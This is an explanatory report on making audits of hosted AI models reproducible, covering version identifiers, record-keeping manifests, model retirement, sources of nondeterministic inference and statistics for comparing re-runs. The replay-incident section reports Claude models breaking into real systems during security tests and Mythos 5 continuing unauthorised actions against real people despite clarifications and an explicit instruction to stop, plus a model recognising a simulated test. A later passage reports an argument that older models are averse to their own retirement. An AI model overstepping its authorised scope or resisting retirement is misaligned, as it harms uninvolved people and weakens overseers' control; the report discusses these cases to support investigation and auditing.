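Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the model is identical bit for bit. This seems too strong if the evaluator can only send prompts, because verifying a hash requires computing it from the files. An evaluator without the files has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Still, a hash identifies the promised version much more precisely than a model name does. Replicate's practice also shows that a commercial host can keep fixed versions available, although a provider with very large models would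 have to pay to keep old ones running.

### A procedure for auditors

Until providers offer something better, an auditor can identify the system under test as follows:

1. Request the most specific identifier available. A content hash is best, followed by a dated snapshot. If there is only an alias, check the change log first and finish the test as quickly as possible.
2. Use the same access route as the people the finding is about. To make a claim about ChatGPT's users, test ChatGPT.
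3. Set every available option explicitly, because defaults can change along with the model. According to OpenAI, gpt-5.1 does no reasoning by default, while its earlier reasoning models default to medium effort.
4. For each request, write down the time, the host, the name requested, the name returned and any fingerprint. Also note the service tier in the response, since OpenAI may process a request in a different tier from the one the tester chose. Record the account type and country once.
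5. Save copies of the change log, the list of aliases and the model's documentation on the first and last day. Abraham and Bucknall had to reconstruct some past documentation from the Internet Archive.
6. Ask the provider to confirm in writing which snapshot answered, and whether its weights, system prompt, filters, routing or numerical precision changed during the test. Ask whether other accounts and regions get the same configuration.
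7. If the test is meant to check a published safety report, ask which snapshot and settings produced each result. If it took place before release, ask what changed between the tested version and the public one.

Providers can decline to answer the last two sets of questions. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers that would oblige providers to disclose certain changes, but for now the auditor can only publish the questions and the replies. A report might state: "We requested gpt-5-2025-08-07 through OpenAI's Responses API from a US account between 3 and 5 March 2026. Every response returned that name. OpenAI did not tell us whether its filters changed during the test."

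## Recording a test so that others can repeat it

A team can repeat another team's test only if the first team recorded what it did, and most published work on hosted models leaves out at least the exact model. For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), Dong, Locatelli and colleagues collected the models named in 74,029 papers on language technology. Only 14% of the references to hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave an exact snapshot. Of the 20,575 papers that used one of these models, 34% relied on at least one that its provider had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every one of these models had been shut down. The counts are approximate because Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole model family when a paper gave only a family name, such as "GPT-4".

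For those 1,348 papers, outsiders can now check only what the researchers saved.

### What to record

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts, including any system prompt, with a hash of each file | The second team retypes a prompt with different spacing and gets a different score |
| Model name requested and model name returned | Nobody can tell which model an alias pointed to |
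| Date and time of each request | A test that ran across an update mixes the answers of two models |
| Host, region and account type | Two teams test different configurations under one name |
| All settings, including those left at their defaults | The provider changes a default, and the second team tests with less reasoning effort |
| Version of the test harness and the software it needs | A change in the scoring code looks like a change in the model |
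| Version of the grader, with its prompt and settings | A stricter grader makes the model look more harmful |
| Raw responses, including errors | Nobody can check the scoring once the model is gone |
| Tool outputs | An agent sees a different web page on the second run, and nobody notices |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Two teams leave out different answers and get different rates |

A second team can use the hashes to confirm that it has the same prompts. If a test set is private, an auditor can publish its hash now and the questions years later, and readers can then check that the questions are unchanged.

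Lost text cannot be recovered from its hash. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool for safety engineers that logs every call to a model. To limit the data it keeps, the tool stores only hashes of the prompts and responses unless the user chooses otherwise. Anyone who still has a response can use the hash to check that it is genuine, but nobody can re-score a response if only its hash was kept. An auditor with dangerous or personal material could instead keep the full text in a restricted archive and publish the hashes.

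Raw responses should include everything the API returned, not just the answer the harness extracted. If the harness accepts only a single letter and the model outputs "The answer is (B)", the harness may record no answer. A second team with the full text can correct this without sending another request.

For tests of AI agents, the record also needs to include the intermediate steps. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, repeatedly ran 32 invented financial cases through a group of ten AI agents that passed reports to one another. The final verdict varied between runs in 25 cases, but the text of the intermediate reports varied in all 32. Much of the variation in the reports may have been harmless rewording, but someone who had saved only the verdicts couldn't have checked whether it was.

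Two honest teams can get different results from the same test if they exclude different prompts. Suppose a provider's filter blocks 60 of 1,000 prompts and the model refuses 470 of the other 940. The refusal rate is 50% if the auditor leaves out the blocked prompts and 53% if the auditor counts them as refusals. Either choice is defensible, but the report has to state which one the auditor made.

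The grader is often a hosted model too, so its provider can change or retire it. An open-weight grader avoids this problem. If only a hosted grader is good enough, the auditor can have people mark a sample of the answers and save their marks, which a later team can use to test a replacement grader.

### A short example

Most of these details fit in a manifest, a small machine-readable file that lists the other files in the record. The invented example below describes a test of how often a model refuses medical questions.

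```yaml
test: medical-refusals-v2
period_utc: 2026-03-03 09:00 to 2026-03-05 17:30
access: OpenAI Responses API, called directly
account: standard paid account, United States
model_requested: gpt-5-2025-08-07
model_returned: gpt-5-2025-08-07 in every response
settings:
  reasoning_effort: medium
  verbosity: medium
  max_output_tokens: 4000
  temperature: not sent
  tools: none
prompts: {file: prompts.jsonl, count: 1000, sha256: 9f2c41ab...}
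system_prompt: {file: system.txt, sha256: 4be1c07d...}
repeats_per_prompt: 5
harness: {git_commit: a81f3e2, container_sha256: 77d0e519...}
grader:
  model: gpt-oss-120b, run locally
  weights_sha256: c3350b6e...
  prompt: {file: grader.txt, sha256: 15aa92f8...}
responses: {file: responses.jsonl, count: 5000, sha256: e60b8d13...}
exclusions: 12 requests that timed out three times
filter_blocks: counted as refusals
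provider_reply: snapshot confirmed, no answer about filters
```

SHA-256 is a common type of hash, and a full SHA-256 hash has 64 characters. The response file should record the time of each request and any error. Tetteh and colleagues' tool writes a similar manifest for each run, including the exact command that started it, and adds a line to a separate log for each call. Software fills in nearly all of this, so the tester has little extra work.

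A tester could still enter a false model name in the manifest or edit it later. Depositing the manifest in a public archive on the day of the test guards against later edits but does not prove which model answered.

### Should conferences require such a record?

The 2026 position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set requirements for papers whose main claims depend on hosted models. Authors would submit machine-readable details of where their results came from, a small set of probes, and a script that reruns the probes at a limited cost. Each probe tests something that should stay constant, such as whether the model returns data in a required format, calls the right tool or refuses a certain request.

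Suppose a paper reports that a model extracts drug doses from medical notes with 95% accuracy, and another team gets 80% a year later. If the script shows that the model's output is now often in the wrong format, the team has a likely explanation within minutes. The position paper predicts that its proposal would make replications more stable and shorten the search for causes when results can no longer be reproduced. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions yet.

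Existing rules can be much looser. A conference checklist appended to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) says that for closed models, other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Access to a hosted model can count as such a path, even though the provider may withdraw that access.

One objection to a stricter rule is that it burdens authors. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist of their own, but they warn against demanding so much that it hurts researchers with few resources, and they want reviewers to treat the items as reporting requirements, not grounds for rejection. The objection is weak for a manifest that software writes but stronger for probes, because authors have to design them and check that they give stable results on an unchanged model.

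Probes can also give false reassurance. A model that has become worse at reading medical notes will still pass every format probe if it returns the right format. The position paper acknowledges that drift-aware reporting would be more reliable if providers published machine-readable changelogs and versioned their models' behaviour, which a conference cannot make them do.

The rerun script also stops working when the provider retires the model, so Dong and colleagues' checklist asks authors for a plan. They can release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that exact replication will be impossible. If a conference has to choose between requiring raw outputs and requiring probes, raw outputs seem better because they stay useful for longer.

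### Re-scoring, replaying and rebuilding

| Use of the record | What it needs | After the model's retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring the stored answers | Raw responses and a grader | Still possible |
| Replaying the same inputs | Prompts, settings and a working copy of the model | Possible only if another host still serves the model or its weights are public |
| Rebuilding the environment | Harness, tools, data and the provider's serving stack | Possible for the tester's side only |

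Re-scoring stored transcripts can reveal things that nobody was looking for at the time of the test, without running the old models again. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 stored transcripts for cases where Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search had missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

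The testers believed that these models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A manifest would probably have recorded that they had no access. The transcripts contained signs of the connection, such as public internet addresses, so a wrong manifest entry can be corrected using raw tool outputs.

Replaying a recorded request can fail even while the model is still in service. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* that it would remove "fast mode" from Claude Opus 4.8 a month later, after which requests using it would return an error. A second team can delete the setting and try again, but its request then differs from the original.

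To rebuild the environment, a second team needs to know how the first installed and started everything. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a package with cleaned-up code, a set-up procedure, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide that documents any corrections.

### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI searched its archive for similar cases, scanning about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

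AISI also wanted to know whether the model would have stopped if it had had better information. Stored transcripts could not show this, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the most serious run from partway through (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They summarised the model's work up to just before a key action, using the same method that had shortened the history in the original test. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool outputs, based on the original transcripts.

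Mythos 5 continued the harmful actions in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said this would harm a real person. After they added an explicit instruction not to proceed, it still proceeded in 3 of 25 samples.

This was not an exact replay, because the original summaries had wrongly described real people as simulated and the researchers replaced that wording throughout. The simulated tools may also have affected the models' behaviour. AISI reported that it left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because the model recognised the simulation so often.

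Few others could repeat the investigation, because AISI had the models' full written reasoning and ran them without their usual cybersecurity filters. A small group of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI was giving METR the transcripts and the access it needed for an independent review, which is probably as close to outside replication as such sensitive material allows.

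### Replaying decisions on newer models

Companies that use hosted models may also have to explain old decisions. If an AI agent rejects a loan application, an examiner may ask the bank six months later how the agent reached that decision.

Han tested what happens when a bank has kept its inputs but the model has changed. The 32 invented cases covered credit, trading, money-laundering checks and investment portfolios. Han ran each case three times on each of four dated Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days, and compared each release's most common verdict with that of the first release. The second release's verdicts matched in every case. Agreement then fell to 90.6%, with three of the 32 verdicts changed. Every change was towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold".

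The third and fourth releases changed different cases. A bank that knew only the overall rate of agreement would not know which old decisions to review.

Anthropic had also withdrawn a control that a replay might need. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature to 0, and Anthropic had never let users fix the seed. Losing the temperature setting made little difference in Han's test, where Opus 5 gave its usual verdict in 959 of 960 runs without it and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 319 of 320 runs at temperature 0. But a small Llama model on Han's own machine gave its usual verdict every time at temperature 0 and only 83% of the time when Han set neither temperature nor seed. Han presents the hosted results as proof that exact replay is not guaranteed, not as estimates of how often it fails.

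The new releases therefore disrupted the replay more than the missing setting did. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even if the cases had been a random sample of real ones, three changes in 32 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 25%. Han also compared releases with different names, so a bank could have avoided the changes by staying with the first release for as long as Anthropic offered it.

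### Retirement and preservation

In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw its code-writing Codex models, which many published studies had used. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the models available through a programme for researchers. Anyone who wanted to replicate those studies then needed OpenAI to admit them to the programme.

Providers now routinely retire models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail, although another host may still offer the same model for a while.

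In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. If a dispute arose over an old safety test, Anthropic could therefore run the model again, or let a regulator or an embedded evaluator do so. It could also reopen access later. But the promise does not include access for outsiders, so it does not help an academic who cannot replicate a test today because the model is no longer available.

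To repeat an old test of a chatbot, Anthropic would need the weights and the serving stack it used at the time. Outsiders would also have to trust that the stored weights were the ones it had served. If a provider published a hash of the weights at release, an inspector could at least check later that the stored file had not changed.

Storing a model costs much less than keeping it available. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard disk. To run the model, the provider has to load that terabyte into the memory of a group of expensive AI chips that could otherwise run a current model. Dong and colleagues note that the cost grows with the number of models a provider serves. Old weights also need protection from theft, and old models may lack newer safeguards.

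A provider could reduce the cost by loading retired models for a few announced weeks each year, since researchers can usually wait. Han suggests escrow, in which an institution deposits the exact model, data and configuration for later re-runs. Escrowing a hosted model would need the provider's consent.

Some people want old models kept for reasons unrelated to research. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that retiring them disrespects them. Whether or not this argument is right, keeping those models publicly available would also help auditors.

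### Open-weight models as a permanent comparison

An auditor can also run the test on an open-weight model and keep a copy of that model. Suppose a hosted model refuses 40% of the prompts in March and the open-weight model refuses 55%. When the auditor repeats both tests in September, the hosted model refuses 31% and the open-weight model still refuses 55%. The harness and the grader are then unlikely to have caused the drop. If both rates had fallen by nine points, the auditor should first suspect the harness or the grader. This check covers only the parts that both tests share, so it would miss a fault in the code that calls the hosted model's API.

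After the hosted model is retired, researchers can still use the open-weight model to test claims about language models in general. If a paper reported that polite requests get fewer refusals, they can try new prompts on the open-weight model and see whether the same is true of it. The results won't show how the retired model would have answered those prompts, so the open-weight model is a poor substitute when the claim is about a particular product.

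Size also limits how well open-weight models can substitute for hosted ones. In Dong and colleagues' sample, 44% of the open-weight models of known size had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many researchers can run a model of that size, but it may behave very differently from a leading hosted one. The largest open-weight models are probably better substitutes, but Dong and colleagues found that their use was concentrated in fewer institutions.

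For the comparison to remain repeatable, the auditor needs to keep a copy of the weights, their hash, and a container with the software that ran them. A link to a download page is not enough, because the developer can remove the file. The report must also identify the model precisely. Dong and colleagues found that 19% of references to open-weight models did not give the number of parameters, so a reader might have to guess which of several downloads to use.

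## Controlling run-to-run variation in a model's output

An auditor who has kept the weights, settings and software can still get two different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw for the seed to control. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts at temperature 0. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model on a local GPU. The study was small and the two models differed in more than where they ran, so it is weak evidence about how much variation hosting adds.

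### From rounding to a different answer

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. As a result, the order of an addition can change its result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the usual number format, $(10^{20} + 0.1) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 0.1$ gives 0.1. Storing $10^{20} + 0.1$ exactly would take 22 digits, and the format keeps about 16, so the first calculation loses the 0.1 before the subtraction. This example comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of zero. Language models usually run in formats that keep only two or three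 digits, so their rounding errors are much larger.

A model's calculations are mostly long sums. The small programs that compute them on a GPU, known as kernels, use whichever order of addition is fastest for the amount of work at hand. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel adding four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, for one request. If that is the only request, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, there is enough work to keep both processors busy without splitting any sums, so the kernel computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two results can differ in their last digits.

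Servers handle many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. The answer an auditor gets can therefore depend on other people's requests, but only through their effect on the shape of the batch, not through their content.

A typical server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but an auditor cannot recreate other users' requests. A popular explanation for the variation is that the GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order. However, when Thinking Machines Lab tested this by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

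These tiny differences usually have no effect, because one token is much more likely than the rest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.6 million token choices by three small models. In about 1% of them, the logprobs of the top two tokens differed by 0.1 or less, and 0.1 is roughly the gap between probabilities of 50% and 45%. Moving the model to a different type of GPU typically shifted the logprob gap by about 0.06, enough to reverse some of these near-ties.

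Once one token differs between two runs, the model continues each run from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again in batches of varying size. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged quickly after the first difference.

Long answers have more chances to diverge. If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, and flips are independent, an answer of $L$ tokens comes out identical with probability

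$$(1-p)^L$$

If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing between runs, a 1,000-token answer will be identical about 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). A 100-token answer will be identical 90% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. In practice, changes cluster where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless used this formula to predict how often answers would diverge, and their median prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate.

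Above temperature 0, a fixed seed is meant to repeat the random draws, but it doesn't fix the probabilities they apply to. Suppose the software picks "yes" whenever the draw is below the probability of "yes", and the draw is 0.6004. If a rounding difference lowers that probability from 0.6005 to 0.6003, the answer changes. The seed may also fail to repeat the draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) notes that the standard function for random selection is unreliable when the server processes requests in batches.

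### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured run-to-run variation by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". An auditor comparing texts would have noticed this difference, but a grader checking facts would not, because both birthplaces are correct.

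The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size had caused the differences, at least on this server.

The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel cut this to 42 seconds. The lab had not put much effort into speed, so others may be able to improve on these figures.

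### Expert routing and different GPUs

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router chooses. Using a different expert can change the result by much more than the rounding error.

Zhao and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they generated text in varying batches and checked it against a fixed reference calculation. They had to discard 24% of tokens for Qwen3-32B, which has no experts, and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size that has them. They consider routing a plausible explanation but did not test it separately. Some designs also limit how many tokens each expert can take, so other users' tokens can affect the calculation directly, as Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out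 in *Vosti*.

A model's output also varies with the type of GPU. Software libraries use different kernels for each type, and the circuits that multiply matrices round intermediate results in undocumented ways that change between generations. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks at temperature 0, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems.

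Run-to-run variation can change scores as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that batch size, GPU count and GPU type all affected answers, especially those of reasoning models. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations.

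Two kernels can also produce different outputs on the same GPU. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) compared two kernels that vLLM treats as interchangeable. Each gave the same text every time a prompt was repeated, but the two gave different texts for all eight test prompts. An auditor who updates the serving software could therefore see every answer change even though the model's weights are the same.

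Some unexplained differences come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This produced up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs in cases that would otherwise have shown none. An auditor should compare the complete prompts, including anything the software adds, before attributing a difference to the hardware.

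### Ways to get the same answer every time

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels throughout. The serving program SGLang adopted Thinking Machines Lab's kernels within weeks. In 50 trials per test, its normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while its deterministic mode always produced one. Each request can also carry its own seed, which makes answers repeatable above temperature 0. vLLM has a similar mode, and its *Batch Invariance* page lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

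The kernels that make output deterministic are slow because they can't adapt to the amount of work, and they slow down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second when SGLang served 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415.

Their alternative, LLM-42, checks the answer after generating it:

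1. The server generates a few dozen tokens at normal speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It runs those tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. If both passes agree, the server releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they disagree, the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the fixed-size pass, and continues from there.

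Requests that don't need determinism skip the check. With one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. Its performance is less clear when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels at high traffic. Each team was promoting its own method, and the set-ups differed. Both teams found that LLM-42 does well when deterministic requests are a small part of a provider's traffic, as audit requests normally would be.

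Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, uses ordinary kernels but always gives them a batch of the same shape. It processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in a batch padded with dummy requests to a fixed size, which was 256 places in their tests. This suits an auditor running thousands of prompts on a private server, but it wastes most of the computation when traffic is light. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch and reports a much smaller slowdown than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

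Servers also vary in ways other than batch size. A server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, and it may reuse stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same opening. An auditor who sends the same system prompt 1,000 times could trigger this reuse on every request except the first. Qin and colleagues define a system as deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and starting seed always give exactly the same raw scores for every possible token, regardless of these variations.

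They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition, using two versions of each. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed, matching in only 27% to 57% of 784 comparisons. Many of these mismatches would not have changed the chosen token, but an auditor still can't assume that a "deterministic" mode works for a model it hasn't been tested on.

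Qin and colleagues' own server, Vosti, has a computer-checked proof that batching, splitting and reuse do not affect the scores. Its results also matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Vosti does not yet support mixture-of-experts models or more than one GPU, so it cannot run most of the largest models.

None of these methods guarantees the same answer on a different type of GPU. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast makes differences less common by calculating with more digits. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, it cut the share of benchmark problems on which the texts differed to at most 0.5%. More digits can't eliminate the differences, because reducing rounding error tenfold only reduces flips about tenfold. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse instead fixes the order of addition in most of the model and uses only operations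 that the floating-point standard defines exactly. It gave identical texts on all three GPU types in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the texts differed on one problem because of a part of the model that ReproFuse does not cover.

Chen's remedy applies to models compressed to 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, so the differences arise only when the kernel multiplies the total by scaling factors and rounds the result. If every scaling factor is a power of two, the multiplication needs no rounding. With such factors, Chen's two kernels gave identical texts for all eight prompts at three model sizes, and the models predicted text almost as well as before. The developer has to compress the model again to do this, which alters an existing 8-bit model.

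| Method | What no longer affects the answer | Reported speed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Batch size | 62% more time than standard vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Batch size | 34% more time on average than its normal mode | Qwen3-8B, H200 |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Batch size | More than twice the time of standard vLLM | Qwen3-8B and 14B |
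| LLM-42 | Batch size, for requests that ask | 2% fewer tokens per second with 1 deterministic request in 11 | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 |
| CoRun | Batch size | 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 |
| BlockLock | Batch size | 5% to 7% more time than standard vLLM | Qwen3-8B and 14B |
| Vosti | Batch size, splitting and reuse | Generates 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than standard vLLM | Llama and Gemma models, H200 |
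| ReproFuse | Batch size and GPU type, in most of the model | 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on A100, L40S and H100 |

The figures have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Most also come from the teams that built the methods. Still, the overhead has clearly fallen since September 2025, at least for small models.

### What an auditor gains from determinism

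An auditor can check a deterministic system by exact comparison. If the auditor re-runs 1,000 stored prompts and every output matches the stored one, the same computation almost certainly ran again. If even one output differs, something in the model, prompt, software or hardware has changed, and the auditor can tell without a statistical test. On an ordinary server, a different output could just mean that traffic was heavier. Checks of which model produced an output can be designed to tolerate this noise, but they are simpler without it.

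Running a model deterministically does not give a representative picture of how the system behaves. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it helps with a dangerous request, and at the service's normal temperature of 1 it refuses 70% of the time. An audit at temperature 0 would find that the model refuses every time, and a second team could reproduce that result exactly, but users would still get help in three out of ten attempts.

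An auditor can use a deterministic server with a published list of seeds, running the test at the temperature that users get and with a different seed for each repeat. The answers then vary as they would for users, but another team with the same set-up can reproduce each one. SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes already allow this for open-weight models. More precise results require more seeds.

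A deterministic answer can also be consistently wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition. A faulty kernel could drop the most likely token in the same way on every run, so a re-run would reproduce the fault.

### Why hosted services rarely offer it

Gond and colleagues suggest that the slowdown from batch-invariant kernels may explain why deterministic modes are still used mostly for debugging and verification. Most customers don't need identical answers, and few would accept slower service so that an auditor could get them. LLM-42 weakens this objection because it would let a provider offer determinism as an option and charge for it. But its prototype has two drawbacks for a commercial service: the check briefly pauses all other requests, and the server can't reuse stored calculations for prompts with the same opening.

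Engineering effort is another obstacle, since new models and chips may need new kernels. But DeepSeek has already done much of this work. It has built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 models, as Qin and colleagues report.

Keeping outputs reproducible over time may be the hardest part. CoRun and Vosti guarantee reproducibility only while the hardware, software and numerical format stay the same. A provider like Anthropic, which serves Claude on three makes of chip, would have to reserve one kind of machine for deterministic requests and keep the old software running, because a faster kernel could change the answers. ReproFuse shows that part of this problem can be solved, but so far only across NVIDIA GPUs and for small models.

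Without such a mode, an auditor of a hosted model can still reduce the variation by asking for short answers, which have fewer tokens that could differ between runs. But *One Token Is Enough* found some variation within a single host even in one-token answers.

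## Deciding whether a re-run agrees with the original

Few hosted models repeat their answers word for word, so an auditor usually has to compare rates. Suppose a model refused 90% of 500 dangerous requests in the original audit. A year later, a second team writes 500 new requests of the same kind, and the model refuses 86% of them. The model may have become more likely to comply, or the new requests may have drawn fewer refusals by chance.

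### The error bar on a rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible prompts. The standard error is the typical distance between the rate in such a sample and the rate across the whole set. For $n$ independent prompts and an observed rate $p$, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 1.3 percentage points for the original audit and 1.6 for the re-run. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, so the intervals run from 87.4% to 92.6% and from 83.0% to 89.0%. They overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is significant. The auditor should test the difference itself, whose standard error is

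$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2} \approx 2.05 \text{ points}$$

The 4-point drop is about 1.95 standard errors. If the true rate were the same both times, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5.1% of the time ($p \approx 0.051$). This is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the auditor has not established a change.

That rule shouldn't carry much weight in a case this close. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two models on 10,042 questions and got $p = 0.049$ and $p = 0.054$ from two standard versions of the same test. The refusal test was also too small. If the true drop were 4 points, it would reach significance only about half the time. Raising that chance, known as the power of the test, to 80% would take about 1,030 prompts per run.

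The formula is unreliable for small tests. If a model refuses all 50 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the auditor had proved that the model always refuses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an alternative formula that most statistics software includes. For 50 refusals out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

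### Prompts that share a template

Auditors often write a template, such as "Explain how to make ___ at home", and fill in ten different substances. If a model refuses one of the ten, it will probably refuse most of the others, so they provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. With $m$ prompts per template, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a template are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if one result determines the rest. With 50 templates of ten prompts and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 3.7. The 500 prompts give as much information as about 135 independent ones, and the original audit's standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.6 points.

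A clustered standard error makes this correction from the data. Miller found that it was three times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test with fewer questions per passage.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how shared templates affect the spread of scores by repeatedly drawing 100 mathematics problems from a larger pool. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Error bars that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

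Clustered error bars don't fully solve the problem when there are few templates. With ten templates, intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu raised coverage to between 93% and 98% by estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions and widening the ordinary intervals to match. An auditor who is still designing a test can avoid most of this problem by writing more templates with fewer prompts each.

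### Several answers to each prompt

A model that draws its answers at random may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. If the auditor collects $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the overall rate is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompts}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}$$

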